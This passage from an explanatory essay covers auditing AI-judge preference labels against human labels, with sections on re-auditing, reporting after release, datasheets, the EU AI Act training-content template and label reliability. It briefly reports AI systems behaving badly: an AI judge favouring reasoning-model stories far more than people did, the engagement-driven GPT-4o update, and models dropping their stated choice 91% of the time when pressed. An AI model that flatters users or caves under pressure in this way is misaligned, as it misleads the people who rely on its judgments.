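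Matched models also need repeated training runs. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of organising human annotation, using a different subset of the data for each. When they first checked that the subsets were similar, reward models trained on them differed by up to 0.6 points, more than the 0.4 points that the simplest form of annotation added. A developer who trained only one model on each kind of label could easily mistake such variation for an effect of the labels.

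### When to repeat the audit

Changing the judge's version, prompt or rubric can change its preferences, so any of these changes should trigger a new audit. The Infant Formula Act similarly requires manufacturers to give notice of a recipe change that might affect nutrients.

A change in the model that writes the responses should also trigger an audit. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used an AI judge that had agreed well with people in its original setting. When newer models wrote the stories, people preferred a reasoning model's story to one from a model without reasoning training 55.2% of the time, while the judge did so 98.3% of the time.

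Sentence length explains only part of this. The judge tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But the two DeepSeek models in the study wrote sentences of nearly the same length, and the judge still chose the reasoning model's story in 19 of 20 pairs. With only 120 stories, the exact figures are uncertain, but a gap of 43 points is far too large to be due to chance. A developer who had relied on the earlier agreement would have trained its next model on a preference that people hardly shared.

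### Reporting after release

Some problems will appear only when people use the model. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compared the qualities that language models associate with engaging answers to the engagement that real answers received on online platforms. The models' preferences were consistent with one another but did not necessarily carry over to the real answers, and the models may have put too much weight on explicitly logical presentation.

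Engagement is a poor target for training, as the GPT-4o update showed, so reports after release should focus on specific faults. A useful report would include what users complained about, which model version they used, and whether the developer traced the fault to the prompts, the responses or the labels. Tracing it requires the records from the start of the audit. The developer should also add confirmed faults to the feature list, so that auditors can look for them next time with a few dozen relevant pairs instead of tens of thousands.

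### What existing formats and rules cover

Researchers proposed standard descriptions of datasets well before AI feedback became common. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, lists questions for a dataset's makers, including who collected the data, how those people were paid, how the labels were produced and what errors are known. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018), by Sarah Holland and colleagues, proposes a short standard summary of a dataset's origin, variables and statistics, modeled on food labels. Both formats can describe preference data, and a datasheet filled in honestly would disclose that a model produced the labels. Neither format calls for human and AI labels on the same pairs, and both are voluntary.

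The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content, following a template. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary must cover every stage of training, including alignment, so preference data falls within its scope. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

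However, the template requires little detail. Providers must give only minimal information about data from users' interactions, which would presumably include ratings like those behind the GPT-4o update. For synthetic data, they must name any model they used that is on the market and describe any that isn't. They need only describe a private dataset from an outside supplier in general terms, unless its use is publicly known. They don't have to give the exact mix of sources, and they can report the total amount of data as one of three very broad ranges. A reader might learn that a provider used both human and synthetic data, but not even roughly what share of the preference labels came from AI.

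The European Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline", and providers may disclose more. The Commission designed it largely to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, which explains why it includes the most-used web domains but no comparison of raters.

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported that month. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so it is too early to know whether the auditors will examine preference data. They could examine it without a new law if the standards gave them access to the labels and the AI judge.

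### Cost, secrecy and unreliable labels

A developer that has just replaced a million human labels can afford a reference set, even though an audit brings back some of the expense that AI feedback was meant to avoid. A set of 10,000 pairs with two raters each would cost $20,000 at a dollar per label, or $200,000 at ten dollars. The set can also improve the judge. Maia Polo and colleagues used between 20 and 320 human labels to recalibrate their judges, and the adjusted scores predicted people's ratings better than the raw ones did. Matched training is more expensive. Training small models would reduce the cost, but a developer couldn't be sure that its largest model would react to the labels in the same way.

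Secrecy is harder to overcome, because laboratories see their preference data as a competitive advantage and governments have not always pushed for openness. In August 2026, the White House was planning to share the details of its framework for vetting new models only with selected companies, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

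An outside auditor could inspect the pairs in private and publish only the differences between human and AI labels, with their margins of error, so the developer wouldn't have to publish its data. Keeping the reference set private would also help, because a published one would probably end up in somebody's training data and become less useful as a check. The public would still have to trust the auditor, and a company that paid for the audit might choose a lenient auditor.

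The strongest objection is that human labels may be too unreliable to serve as a standard. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then justify their choice. In 200 of the trials, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed the swap in 91% of those trials, and one participant praised the accuracy of a rejected answer that called Lucifer a planet. Thirty-nine people detected none of their four swaps during the task, although nine of them described the swapping when asked afterwards.

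The experiment casts more doubt on raters' explanations than on their choices, because each participant chose before the swap. This is a reason to be cautious about using written explanations to discover unnamed preferences. A bigger worry for an audit is that Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels on the same data only 56.1% of the time. If all disagreement were random error, raters with 56% agreement would have to label about four times as many pairs as raters with 75% agreement to reveal the same preference.

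AI judges aren't obviously steadier. In a similar test, Wu told fifteen models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine almost always objected. But when Wu correctly stated a model's choice and then pressed it to switch, the typical model switched 91% of the time.

Unreliable labels also make an audit more necessary, because they barely change the usual scores. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels in a training set at random, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Detecting that level of damage required either several trained models or a reference set known to be clean.

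Developers can improve the human labels by giving raters more time, search engines and a way to run code, and by asking some of them the same question twice. They should be more careful about AI assistance. In the Skywork project, the annotation method that helped the reward model most let people consult leading language models. This may produce better labels, but raters may also pick up the models' preferences, and the audit would then understate the difference between human and AI feedback.
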